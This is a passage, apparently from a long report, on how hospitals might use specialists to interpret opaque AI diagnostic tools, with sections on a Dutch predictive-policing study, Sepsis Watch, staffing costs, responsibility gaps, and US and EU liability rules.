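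The officers then asked for a tool that would show why particular squares turned red, but the data scientists gave them only a list of the variables in the model. The model was a logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method that many people would class as interpretable, but it had 47 variables and made so many predictions that nobody could follow it in practice. Choosing a simple type of model may therefore reduce the need for an interpreter less than its supporters hope.

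The officers searched police records and found what looked like a fault. When a house was burgled while a family was out, the report gave a range of possible times, such as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. The officers worked out that the system used only the start of the range, which would make burglaries seem to happen in the morning. The data scientists defended their method and did not adopt the officers' alternative. An intermediary who finds a problem can do little about it if the developers will not listen.

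The officers could not explain the predictions, so they began to edit them. They cut the average number of time slots from 28 to five and the number of locations from 56 to two. They removed burglary predictions for places with no burglaries in the previous week and added details that might explain the remaining predictions, such as old locks, student housing or a known suspect nearby. They could not tell whether any of these details had influenced the model. The managers much preferred the new reports and invited the officers to present their advice at management meetings.

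Eventually the officers stopped relying on the Crime Anticipation System. They commissioned a spreadsheet tool that sorted past crimes in ways they could follow, and based their advice on that. Sometimes they checked the system afterwards to see whether its predictions matched. By the end, they were showing managers a single slide with a recommendation and no source. The managers usually followed the recommendation and did not know that it was no longer based on the system's predictions.

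### Whether it could happen in a hospital

The police officers may have given better advice than the software. Waardenburg and colleagues studied how the work changed and did not compare their accuracy. But some of the officers' edits look unwise. They deleted burglary predictions for areas with no recent burglaries, although those predictions are the most useful because the police already know about last week's burglaries. The Duke nurse complained about a similar habit of dismissing sepsis alerts because the patient's vital signs are normal.

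An interpreting specialist in a hospital would face similar pressures. She could not see the model's reasoning, she would have other information that she understood better, and busy doctors would want a short answer. Over time, she might give them her own opinion and call it an interpretation of the tool.

Several things at Duke made this less likely. The nurses could not silently drop a red card, and the doctor could examine the patient and often learn within hours whether the alert was right. Doctors also have more reason than police managers to ask for evidence, because they have to justify treatment to patients and colleagues. These protections are weaker for a five-year cancer risk score, which nobody can check at the bedside. They are also weaker if the doctor receives only the specialist's report, not the tool's result.

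Hidden editing would mislead the steward as well. Suppose the referral clinic's nodule software produces its usual 180 flags in a month, 90 of them correct, and a specialist reviews them before the radiologists see any. She removes 80 flags, including 70 false alarms and 10 cancers.

| Invented figures for one month | Flags from the software | Flags the radiologists see |
|---|---|---|
| All flags | 180 | 100 |
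| Flags that are right | 90 (50%) | 80 (80%) |
| Cancers with no flag | 10 | 20 |

The radiologists would think the software had become much more accurate, although the number of unflagged cancers had doubled. If the software later drifted, the specialist's editing might hide that too. Something like this happened at the police station, which won a national award after burglaries fell by 47% in a year. In internal messages, the managers gave the algorithm much of the credit, although the officers were by then discarding most of its predictions and burglary may have fallen for unrelated reasons.

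A hospital can reduce this risk by recording the tool's result, the specialist's advice and the doctor's decision separately. The steward can then work out how often each was right. She could also check the specialist by counting how many of the tool's errors the specialist corrected and how many of its right answers the specialist changed. Without those records, the doctor would have replaced a result she cannot check with an opinion that is just as hard to check.

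### What it would take to staff the role

Duke kept the workload small by asking the nurse to make calls about only 21 or so patients a day. A specialist who interpreted every AI result in a hospital would have far more to do. For example, if a hospital's tools produced 400 results a day and each took 10 minutes to interpret, the work would take about 67 hours a day and occupy more than eight full-time specialists. If the tools ran every day of the year and each specialist worked 1,800 hours a year, the hospital would need to employ about 14.

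People usually reply that only difficult cases need a specialist, just as a family doctor refers only some patients to a cardiologist. This greatly reduces the specialists' work, but by less than the drop in the number of cases, because difficult cases take longer.

| Illustrative figures | Results a day | Minutes each | Hours a day | Specialists on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every result | 400 | 10 | 67 | 8.3 |
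| One in four | 100 | 20 | 33 | 4.2 |
| One in twenty | 20 | 30 | 10 | 1.3 |

Night cover is a separate expense. A hospital needs about five people to keep one post filled around the clock, however few calls come in. If the specialist works only during the day, a doctor who gets a puzzling result at 2 a.m. has to wait or decide alone, and she may be less prepared to do so if she has always relied on the specialist. At Duke, the emergency doctors did not see the Sepsis Watch screen, so they had little chance to learn how the tool behaved. The hospital avoided paying for a new night rota by giving the Sepsis Watch tablet to nurses already on duty, but those nurses could not answer questions about the model.

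Recruiting 14 people with the training that Marwaha and colleagues describe would be hard, because a programme such as UCSD's takes two fellows a year. A hospital that wanted interpreting specialists soon would probably have to add the work to existing jobs, as Duke did.

### Who would pick out the difficult cases

Referral works only if somebody recognises which results need it. If the tools are right 90% of the time, 40 of the day's 400 results are wrong. Suppose clinicians refer 20 results to the specialist. If they choose at random, she sees about two of the 40 errors. If they are good at spotting errors and half of their referrals are wrong results, she sees 10. Even if every referral were an error, she would see only 20.

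Clinicians are likely to refer results that surprise them. These referrals would include many false alarms, but few cases in which the clinician and the tool make the same mistake or both miss a cancer. The trial of misleading explanations with medical students showed that clinicians' doubts are not a dependable signal either.

Software could instead choose the cases, referring every score near the threshold, every scan with thick slices and every patient from a group that the developer did not test. This takes little effort and doesn't depend on anyone's mood or workload, but it finds only the problems that somebody has anticipated. Sepsis Watch chose its cases by a score and a set of rules, so nobody phoned about a patient whose card stayed yellow. Some patients went to intensive care without a call, which shows the weakness of this method.

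Reviewing a random sample of the results that nobody had referred would fill part of this gap. If the specialist reviewed 10 a day, at 10 minutes each, she would spend less than two hours and see about one error. She would still miss nearly all the others, but after a few months she would know what kinds of error the clinicians and the software were failing to refer, and could change the referral rules.

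### Who employs the intermediary

A hospital short of specialists might accept one from the company that sold the tool. That person could know things the hospital's own staff would struggle to find out, such as what changed in the last update. But she would have the same conflict of interest as a supplier that trains hospital staff, because her employer would lose money if the hospital stopped using the product. Even the Dutch data scientists, who had no product to sell to the station, defended their system when the officers questioned it.

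Duke's staff built Sepsis Watch, ran it and wrote much of the research about it, and from July 2019 the model was available commercially through a licence to a company, Cohere Med. But the staff also published doctors' complaints, and an anthropologist with separate funding studied how the system affected people's work. A hospital using a supplier's specialist could add a similar independent check by having its own steward compare the specialist's advice with what happened to patients. It could also limit the specialist to facts about the product, such as who took part in its tests, and leave advice about whether to rely on a particular result to someone the supplier does not pay.

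## Can a clinician be responsible for advice that cannot be checked?

A hospital that records the tool's result, the specialist's advice and the doctor's decision separately can find out later which of them was wrong, but it still has to decide who should answer for any harm. Under the usual test, described in *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, people's responsibility for an outcome depends on how much control they had over it and whether they could have foreseen it. Ignorance is called culpable, and does not excuse them, when they should have known better.

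A clinician who uses an opaque tool has formal control because she can override any result, but she often cannot tell which results to override. Verdict's *The Physician's Conundrum* (2021) also points out that the physician and the software share in the decision, which makes it harder to say how much of it was hers.

### A missed cancer

Suppose the referral clinic scans a 66-year-old woman. The radiologist sees a nodule and puts the chance of cancer at about 30%. The software scores the scan at 0.31, below the threshold, so it shows no flag. The chest physician was planning a biopsy, but the missing flag makes him hesitate, so he calls the interpreting specialist. She confirms that the slices are thin enough, that the developer tested the software on similar patients and that its recent results are normal, and tells him he can rely on the software. He cancels the biopsy and books another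 scan for six months later, by which time the cancer has spread.

The specialist's advice was reasonable. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a missing flag divides the odds of cancer by nine, so the patient's odds fell from 3:7 to 1:21. Among 22 such patients, the advice would be right for 21 and wrong for one. (This assumes that the software and the radiologist make unrelated errors. If they tend to miss the same cancers, the risk is higher.)

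### Whether anybody is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it will behave and can be held responsible for its faults, while an operator who ignores the manual can be held responsible for misusing it. A machine that learns takes its behaviour from data, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be fairly held responsible for everything it does. He thought society would keep using these machines and would therefore have to face this gap in responsibility.

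His argument applies only partly to the missed cancer. Nobody wrote a rule that gave this scan a score of 0.31, and nobody at the clinic could have foreseen the error. But the nodule software does not keep learning after installation, and its developer measured how often it fails. The developer and the hospital knew that it would fail to flag about ten of the clinic's 100 monthly cancers. They can be held responsible for accepting that rate, even though they could not have known which patients it would affect.

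In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that the gap exists. He argued that holding someone responsible can mean several things, such as judging what an action reveals about their values, asking for their reasons or demanding that they make amends. If one of these does not fit a case, another may. Nothing in the missed cancer case suggests that anyone had bad values, but the patient can still ask the physician why he cancelled the biopsy, the specialist why she recommended relying on the software, and the hospital why it bought software that misses one cancer in ten. They can all give reasons without knowing how the model works.

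Mishra also argues in *Black-box AI in Medicine* that doctors can use opaque models accountably without explanations. This is convincing if accountability requires only a good reason for relying on the tool, which the specialist had. But the patient may still want an explanation of why the software missed her cancer, which nobody can give her.

Tigard's view also makes it easy to find someone to question, but that person may not be the one who could have prevented the harm. The patient will probably question the physician first, because he is the one she knows.

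### How blame reaches the wrong person

Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who studied Duke's nurses with Watkins, described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, and so protects the system and its makers.

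One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misread the state of the reactor partly because of a misleading control-room light. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in confusing conditions. The operators and pilots made real mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts focused on those mistakes and neglected the design of the surrounding systems.

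Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, warn that a clinician can become a "liability sink" who draws liability away from others, as a heat sink draws heat away from a component. They say this can happen when a company responds to its tool's weaknesses by adding a clinician as a final check. If a patient is harmed, the company's earlier decisions may have contributed, but the clinician had no control over them.

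Lawton and colleagues studied the use of such tools in mock consultations, in which NHS clinicians had to decide whether to move a patient with diabetes to insulin or whether to advise a caesarean. Each clinician consulted with actors in three scenarios, using software that simulated AI. The researchers compared six ways of using the tool. In some it only displayed information, in some it made a recommendation, and in some it dealt with the patient directly and left the clinician to approve or veto the decision. Clinicians and actors worried about what would happen if the tool and the clinician disagreed, and both thought the clinician would be liable regardless.

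That finding concerns what people expect, and courts may decide otherwise. But the expectation can affect care, because a clinician who expects to be blamed may switch the tool off. Similarly, in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians said they remained accountable even when they did not fully control how an AI system worked, and patients wanted an identifiable human to make the decision. The researchers caution that how they asked about responsibility may have encouraged answers centred on the physician.

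Blame can also be unfair because hindsight makes each error look avoidable. Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers (2025), in *Calibrating AI Reliance*, argue that physicians face a superhuman demand to know exactly when to trust a tool and when to override it. Medindia's *Who is Responsible When AI Fails in Medicine?*, a news report on a brief in JAMA Health Forum, likewise calls these expectations unrealistic and recommends more support from organisations.

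The doctor who overrode a tool in 50 of 1,000 patients shows how unrealistic the demand is. Her overrides left patients better off overall, but 80 of her decisions were still wrong. She had accepted a wrong result in 65 of them and overridden a right one in 15. A critic who looked only at those 80 patients could accuse her of trusting the tool too much in most cases and too little in the rest.

An interpreting specialist could face this criticism far more often than any of the doctors she advises. Suppose 25 physicians each ask her about 40 patients a year who resemble the woman with the missed cancer, and each time she endorses the absence of a flag. About 45 of her 1,000 endorsements will be wrong, even if she makes no avoidable mistakes. Each physician will have followed only about two of the wrong ones. A hospital that counted bad outcomes would therefore conclude that the specialist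 was dangerous and the physicians were fairly safe.

The specialist would also be convenient to blame. The physician could say that he took expert advice, the developer that a qualified person approved the result, and the hospital that it had hired someone to prevent such errors. She would be the new moral crumple zone. To judge her fairly, the hospital would have to compare her error rate with the rate of one in 22 that her advice implied, and with what happened when physicians decided without her.

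### Duties a clinician can meet in advance

In *Responsibility beyond Design* (2022), the philosophers Martin Sand, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma avoid some of this unfairness by asking what a physician who uses medical AI ought to do, instead of whom to blame after harm occurs. They call this forward-looking responsibility. The duties they propose include understanding the range in which a tool's outputs are reliable, being aware that one's own skill may decline, and watching for a decline in the tool's accuracy.

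In the missed-cancer case, the physician met the first duty by asking whether the software was reliable for this patient. The department met the second if the radiologist formed her opinion before she saw the software's result. If everyone did what they should, the physician does not deserve blame for the miss, but he still owes the patient an honest account of what happened and prompt treatment.

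The third duty is harder to justify for individual physicians. In the earlier example, no radiologist could have recognised the drift from her own cases after the scanner setting changed. If the hospital held her to this duty, it would be blaming her for something she could not have seen. The duty belongs to the steward, and the clinician's duty should be to report results that look wrong.

*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* argues for a principle that would settle such cases: nobody should design or introduce an AI tool in a way that requires physicians to do a review they are unable to do. A hospital could test each proposed duty by asking how a competent clinician would carry it out under normal working conditions.

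The same test applies to an interpreting specialist. She can tell the physician what she checked, how many patients her figures come from and what she could not find out. She can also correct her advice when new information arrives. She cannot promise that the software is right about this patient, so "you can rely on it" was a poor way to put her conclusion, even though her checks were sound. If she had said "about one in 22 patients like her would still have cancer", the physician would have known how much risk remained.

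Defining duties in advance does not settle what should happen when someone breaches one. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* holds that a clinician's moral responsibility for harm depends on whether they used the system with sufficient care. The treating clinician generally remains responsible unless the technology had a fault they could not have foreseen or discovered. This exception protects clinicians from blame for such faults but leaves open who should answer for them.

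### Dividing responsibility by who could have known

On 13 October 2026, the AMA published a framework for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out clinical functions with some independence. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that, under the framework, health care providers should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm. The framework is not binding, and the nodule software is not agentic, but these four criteria can help divide responsibility for the missed cancer. Each participant's share depends on why the advice was wrong.

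| What happened | Who could have known | Who should answer, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone took proper care, and the software missed the cancer | Nobody, for this patient | The hospital and developer, for accepting the tool's error rate |
| The specialist knew of the radiologist's suspicion but quoted the average risk for all unflagged patients | The specialist | The specialist, for misleading advice |
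| The physician did not mention that the patient had had bowel cancer | The physician | The physician, for leaving out a fact that changed the advice |
| An audit had shown that the software was missing twice as many cancers, but nobody told the specialist | The steward and managers | The steward and managers, for failing to warn users |
| The developer altered the model without telling the hospital | The developer | The developer, for hiding the change |

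These mistakes could change the decision. Ten of the clinic's 820 unflagged patients have cancer, or one in 82. A specialist who quoted that figure would understate this patient's risk almost fourfold, because most unflagged patients, unlike this one, do not have a nodule that worries a radiologist. If the software's accuracy had drifted to its June level, the risk would be about one in ten. A physician might reasonably cancel a biopsy at one in 82 and go ahead with it at one in ten.

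An interpreting specialist therefore closes part of the responsibility gap. Without her, nobody at the clinic would have the job of finding out about the slices, the test patients or the latest audit, and the physician might never learn about them. She is responsible for those facts, and she shares the blame if she gets them wrong or endorses a result without checking. But part of the gap remains when everyone takes proper care and the software still misses a cancer, because neither she nor anyone else involved in the decision could have foreseen the error.

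Under the principle of culpable ignorance, people are responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew. Judging them only on what they knew would reward them for not finding out. A manager who cancelled the monthly audits could truthfully say that nobody had told him about the drift. The hospital then has to decide how much testing it could reasonably expect, which is hard for a small clinic that sees ten cancers a month.

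Dividing responsibility can also leave the patient with five people to ask and no clear account of what happened. The hospital can avoid this by naming one clinician to explain the error to her and deciding separately who caused it. That clinician would usually be the physician, since patients in the prostate cancer study wanted an identifiable human to have made the decision. Explaining the error should not require him to accept fault for the developer's update.

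### Owning the treatment decision

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argue in an October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that clinicians must keep responsibility for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. UVA Research News summarises the commentary in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

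Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But a diagnosis does not determine what to do next, which depends on the risks a particular patient should accept. Trials and guidelines describe the people researchers studied, and a doctor's own patients often have other illnesses, different circumstances or goals that a trial did not measure. A doctor may therefore have good reason to depart from the technically correct answer, and someone has to be responsible for that choice. Parsons and Rodman think a person who will face the consequences weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". They add that clinicians really own a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in how it turns out.

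By this standard, the physician who cancelled the biopsy as soon as the specialist approved the result was responsible for the decision in name only. He could have told the patient that about one in 22 people in her position has cancer, that a biopsy might puncture her lung, and that a scan in three months would be safer than a scan in six months. A patient who dreads waiting might choose the biopsy, while one with poor lungs might prefer the early scan. The physician did not need to understand the software to have that conversation, and the specialist could not have had it for him because she had not examined the patient and did not know what the patient wanted.

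The physician is therefore responsible for the treatment, and the specialist for the risk estimate on which he based it. Neither is excused because the other did good work, so she is still at fault if her estimate was careless, and he is if he never discussed the options.

A personal stake can lead to worse decisions. A physician who fears blame for a missed cancer may order an unnecessary lung biopsy, because a punctured lung is easier to defend than a late diagnosis. Parsons and Rodman's argument works better when the stake is the relationship with a patient the doctor expects to see again than when it is the fear of a complaint.

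Ownership may also lead to worse decisions for some patients. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes a prediction from the JAMA essay on autonomous AI that AI alone will probably do best at "cognitive medical functions". If that is right, a physician who insisted on forming his own view of the nodule might do harm. Parsons and Rodman could reply that no calculation can settle how much risk a patient should accept. That is a good answer for the choice between a biopsy and another scan, but it does not show that the physician should override the software's estimate of whether the nodule is cancer.

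In the framework that TechTarget describes, the AMA and the non-profit Digital Medicine Society take a position close to Parsons and Rodman's. They say that tasks will change but physicians will remain ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect a patient's goals and circumstances. Neither they nor Parsons and Rodman report evidence that patients do better when a clinician is responsible for the decision, so their argument is mainly ethical.

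### What professional regulators expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline physicians in the United States. Its ethics committee's guidance on AI (FSMB, 2024) covers subjects including education, human accountability, consent, privacy and liability. The central statement, quoted by JD Supra, is that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. According to Law360, this holds even if the hospital or another employer supplied the tool.

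That is stricter than the AMA's October framework, because it holds physicians responsible for tools they may not have chosen and cannot inspect. The guidance does allow boards to consider context. It classes administrative tasks as low risk and clinical decision support as high risk, and calls for more scrutiny the closer a tool comes to practising medicine. Under the guidance, physicians who follow an AI recommendation should also be able to explain why. The chest physician could do so by recording the radiologist's opinion, the one-in-22 estimate and the patient's preference, which would be a much stronger rationale than "the specialist said it was reliable".

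The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, relies on general professional standards. Its *Good medical practice*, in the edition in effect since January 2024, requires doctors to work within the limits of their competence. The council also expects them to be able to explain and justify their decisions. Doctors can apply these standards to an AI result, but the standards do not specify how much a doctor must know about a tool before relying on it, or when to consult a specialist. Smith and colleagues raised this objection before the new edition appeared.

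On 12 November 2026 the AMA and the FSMB released the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability for AI. According to the announcement, the proceedings set out lessons and priorities for modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce (cfelixcpa, 2026, *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*). The AMA's *AI and the Practice of Medicine* treats the subject as raising fundamental questions about physicians' responsibility for patient care. A board cannot enforce priorities as rules, so the 2024 guidance is probably still the closest thing to a common American standard. Three days before the proceedings were released, AMA delegates voted to seek legal protection for physicians who decline AI advice (NewsBreak, *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*).

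Professional regulators also have limited power over anyone they don't license. BOC's *Session 2 AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), a set of conference slides from the body that certifies American athletic trainers, notes that a board has authority over the practitioner who uses a tool, while legislation determines whether it has authority over the tool itself. Licensing the software as a doctor could extend that authority, but AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, published in November 2026, rules this out.

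This limit affects interpreting specialists too. If the specialist is a physician, as Mahajan and Bates propose, a medical board can investigate her advice as well as the chest physician's decision. If she is a health information counselor without a medical licence, the board generally cannot investigate her advice, and it could discipline only the chest physician even if it concluded that the counselor was mostly at fault.

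## Who is legally liable, and how an intermediary would change it

Unlike a medical board, a patient can take action against anyone she believes has harmed her, including a counselor without a medical licence, a hospital or a software company. To win compensation, she has to prove a legal claim. The two main kinds of claim are negligence and product liability.

### Negligence and defective products

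Negligence means causing harm through carelessness. To prove it in either the United States or Germany, a patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

In the hypothetical case of the missed cancer, the chest physician cancelled a biopsy because the software flagged nothing and an interpreting specialist told him he could rely on it. The physician clearly owed the patient a duty of care. A court would have to decide whether a reasonably careful physician could have waited six months when about one in 22 such patients has cancer, and whether an earlier biopsy would have changed the outcome. If the cancer had already spread before the first scan, the patient could lose the lawsuit even if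 the physician had been careless.

American juries usually decide such cases after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts. According to Tacconelli and colleagues, courts in both countries have moved from asking what doctors customarily do towards asking what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example if its managers ignore an audit showing that the software misses twice as many cancers as before.

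In a product liability claim, the patient sues the maker and tries to show that the product's design, manufacture or warnings were defective. One missed cancer does not show a defect, because software with a stated sensitivity of 90% misses one cancer in ten when it works as intended. The patient would have a stronger claim if an update had made the software worse, or if the developer knew that it often missed cancers in similar patients and did not warn anyone.

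*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, points out that opacity makes it hard to establish what caused an error. But the patient may be able to show the cause without explaining how the model produced its score. If an expert ran her scan through the pre-update version and it scored 0.58 instead of 0.31, a court could infer that the update removed the flag. She would need access to both versions, and perhaps only the developer has them.

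American patients face two further obstacles. Some courts have treated software as a service or as information, which product liability law may not cover. Federal law blocks many state claims about devices that went through the FDA's full premarket approval, though usually not claims about devices cleared through 510(k), the more common route.

### The doctor as "learned intermediary"

Most American states follow the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker of a prescription drug or medical device fulfils its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The "learned intermediary" is the treating doctor, not a specialist whom a hospital hires to interpret AI results. The doctrine assumes that the doctor can weigh the product's risks against the patient's condition. If the doctor ignores an adequate warning, the patient's claim is normally against the doctor, but the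 maker can still be liable if the warning was inadequate.

Some warnings about AI diagnostic tools fit this doctrine well. A radiologist who reads that the nodule software needs slices no more than 2 mm thick can check the scan and ask for thinner ones. A warning that the software misses one cancer in ten fits less well, because she can allow for the average risk but cannot tell which patients it will affect. With a drug label's allergy warning, she could identify the patients at risk. A label with only the instruction "use clinical judgement" is even less useful to her, although it may help the developer in court.

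The doctrine also assumes that the warning reaches the person who makes the decision. A hospital's steward may have chosen the software and read its manual long before the radiologist first saw one of its flags. If the radiologist never received the manual, the developer could argue that the hospital should have passed it on.

Under an exception in the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a maker should warn patients directly if it has reason to know that health care providers will not be in a position to reduce the risk. A patient could argue that this exception applies to opaque software. But a direct warning would rarely prevent the harm, because patients would be even less able than their doctors to recognise a wrong result.

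Courts have had few chances to settle these questions, and Tacconelli and colleagues note that there are too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama about a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023, and courts elsewhere may not follow it. Other developers still have an obvious reason to put a similar clause in their contracts, whether or not doctors can assess the software.

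### The FDA's test for software that clinicians can review

Whether a clinician can assess a recommendation also affects how the United States regulates software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or monitoring equipment.
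2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables her to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

| Tool | How it fares under the test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule software | Fails the first condition because it analyses an image | Medical device |
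| Machine-learned sepsis score | May fail the fourth, especially if doctors must act urgently | Probably a medical device |
| Program that matches a patient to a published guideline | Can pass if it shows the guideline and the patient details it used | Exempt |

The word "basis" could mean the software's calculations or the evidence behind them. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, mostly takes it to mean the evidence. It recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which patient information it uses, how they developed it, and how it performed in testing. A clinician does not have to retrace every step of the calculations. An interpreting specialist would also examine mainly the tool's inputs and track record.

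The guidance is stricter about urgent decisions, because a clinician in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review anything. The 2026 revision is more lenient in one respect. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

AI tools can reach patients without FDA clearance even when their errors are serious. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the technology company Cognizant, reports that hospitals deployed the Epic sepsis model as decision-support software, so only the hospitals oversaw it. An outside evaluation found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

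Having a specialist explain a result over the phone probably would not make software exempt, because the fourth condition concerns what the software itself enables its user to do. A developer might try to avoid this problem by naming trained specialists as the intended users. That could be reasonable if the specialists really made the decisions, but it would be misleading if family doctors acted on the results. The FDA's classification does not decide a negligence claim, because a doctor can be careful or careless with either a cleared device or an exempt one.

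### How the AMA would divide liability

The AMA published a liability framework on 29 October 2026, two weeks after its framework for agentic AI. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes it as a more detailed account of which parties should answer for decisions and failures involving clinical AI. The AMA assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to serve as the safeguard against patient harm from AI when so much of a tool's development and deployment is outside their control.

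Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. A hospital that agreed to indemnify the nodule software's developer might have to pay for harm the developer caused. The patient would still receive compensation, but the developer would have less reason to fix the fault.

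On 9 November the AMA's delegates adopted a policy calling for new legislation. By the accounts of Bettelheim and NewsBreak, the AMA wants laws under which:

- physicians are not liable when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended
- physicians are not liable for declining to use a tool or follow its recommendation
- vendors, manufacturers or distributors are liable for harm from defective products
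- hospitals, insurers or vendors that require physicians to use a product are responsible for the harmful errors that result
- AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

Together, the first two proposals could protect a physician whether she accepts or rejects a tool's advice. Suppose a radiologist carelessly dismisses a correct flag and the patient's cancer spreads. The software was not defective, so the patient has no claim against the developer. If the new law also protected the radiologist, the patient might have nobody to sue. Legislators could avoid this by providing that disagreeing with a tool is not in itself evidence of negligence, while leaving the radiologist liable for misreading the scan.

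The proposal about mandatory tools is easier to defend. A physician who is not allowed to refuse a tool has little control over the risk, and the hospital that required it could have tested it first.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the tools perform. According to Bettelheim, they say many systems are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to identify. That is a good reason to require developers to disclose more, but it does little to justify excusing hospitals from monitoring. In the drift example, the steward found the extra missed cancers by comparing the tool's flags with diagnoses, which the developer could not have done without the hospital's data.

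AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approaches to generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Less monitoring would leave patients and developers with less evidence in a liability claim.

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI developers over who will control and be responsible for AI agents. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes him as saying that providers are liable in most states when something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool. He thought this might begin to change. Utah was considering shared liability, and Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, had obtained malpractice insurance. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California,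 Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country were concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. He was speaking of AI in general, so courts may not have ruled the same way in medical cases.

Physicians may also face claims outside malpractice law. The AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* objects to a federal nondiscrimination rule that exposes physicians to penalties if they rely on algorithms whose results cause discriminatory harm to patients. An interpreting specialist could help by finding out whether a tool performs worse for a particular group. Her findings would also make it harder for the hospital to claim that it did not know about the problem.

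### The European Union

The EU has changed its product liability law more than the United States has. Member states must adopt the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market after that date and expressly covers software, including AI. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

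Two rules in the directive make this easier for users of opaque software. If a claimant presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court can presume them. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption. A patient who suspected that an update had removed her flag would therefore have a better chance of obtaining both versions of the software.

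National law still mainly governs fault-based claims against doctors and hospitals. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* describes a second EU proposal, which would have made evidence easier to obtain in negligence claims involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. EU law may therefore help a patient who sues the developer but not one who sues the specialist, because the specialist's advice is a service and not a product.

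A hospital can become a manufacturer under the directive if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service. A steward who chooses a threshold from the options the developer provides probably would not make the hospital a manufacturer, but one who retrains the model on local scans might. A hospital should therefore take legal advice before retraining a model to correct drift.

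The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, deals with safety duties and not compensation. It classes most AI diagnostic devices as high-risk, and their developers must design them so that people can oversee them. The overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias and disregard the result. Cognizant summarises the corresponding duties of organisations that use such systems, which include hospitals. They must:

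- follow the developer's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor how the system operates
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- report serious incidents immediately to the developer and the authorities.

An interpreting specialist or steward could fill the oversight role, but would need authority as well as competence. Duke's nurses had neither training in the sepsis model nor authority over treatment. A specialist who could advise but never stop anyone from acting on a result might also lack the authority the Act requires.

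Hospitals have longer to prepare than the original Act allowed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 National Law Review article, reports that an amending law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under other EU safety laws, so it applies to the nodule software.

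The Act's duty on AI literacy began earlier, in February 2025. It originally required developers and users of AI to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have replaced this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy, so a hospital should check the amended text before relying on older summaries. Under either wording, a record that radiologists had attended a course would not prove that they understood false alarms.

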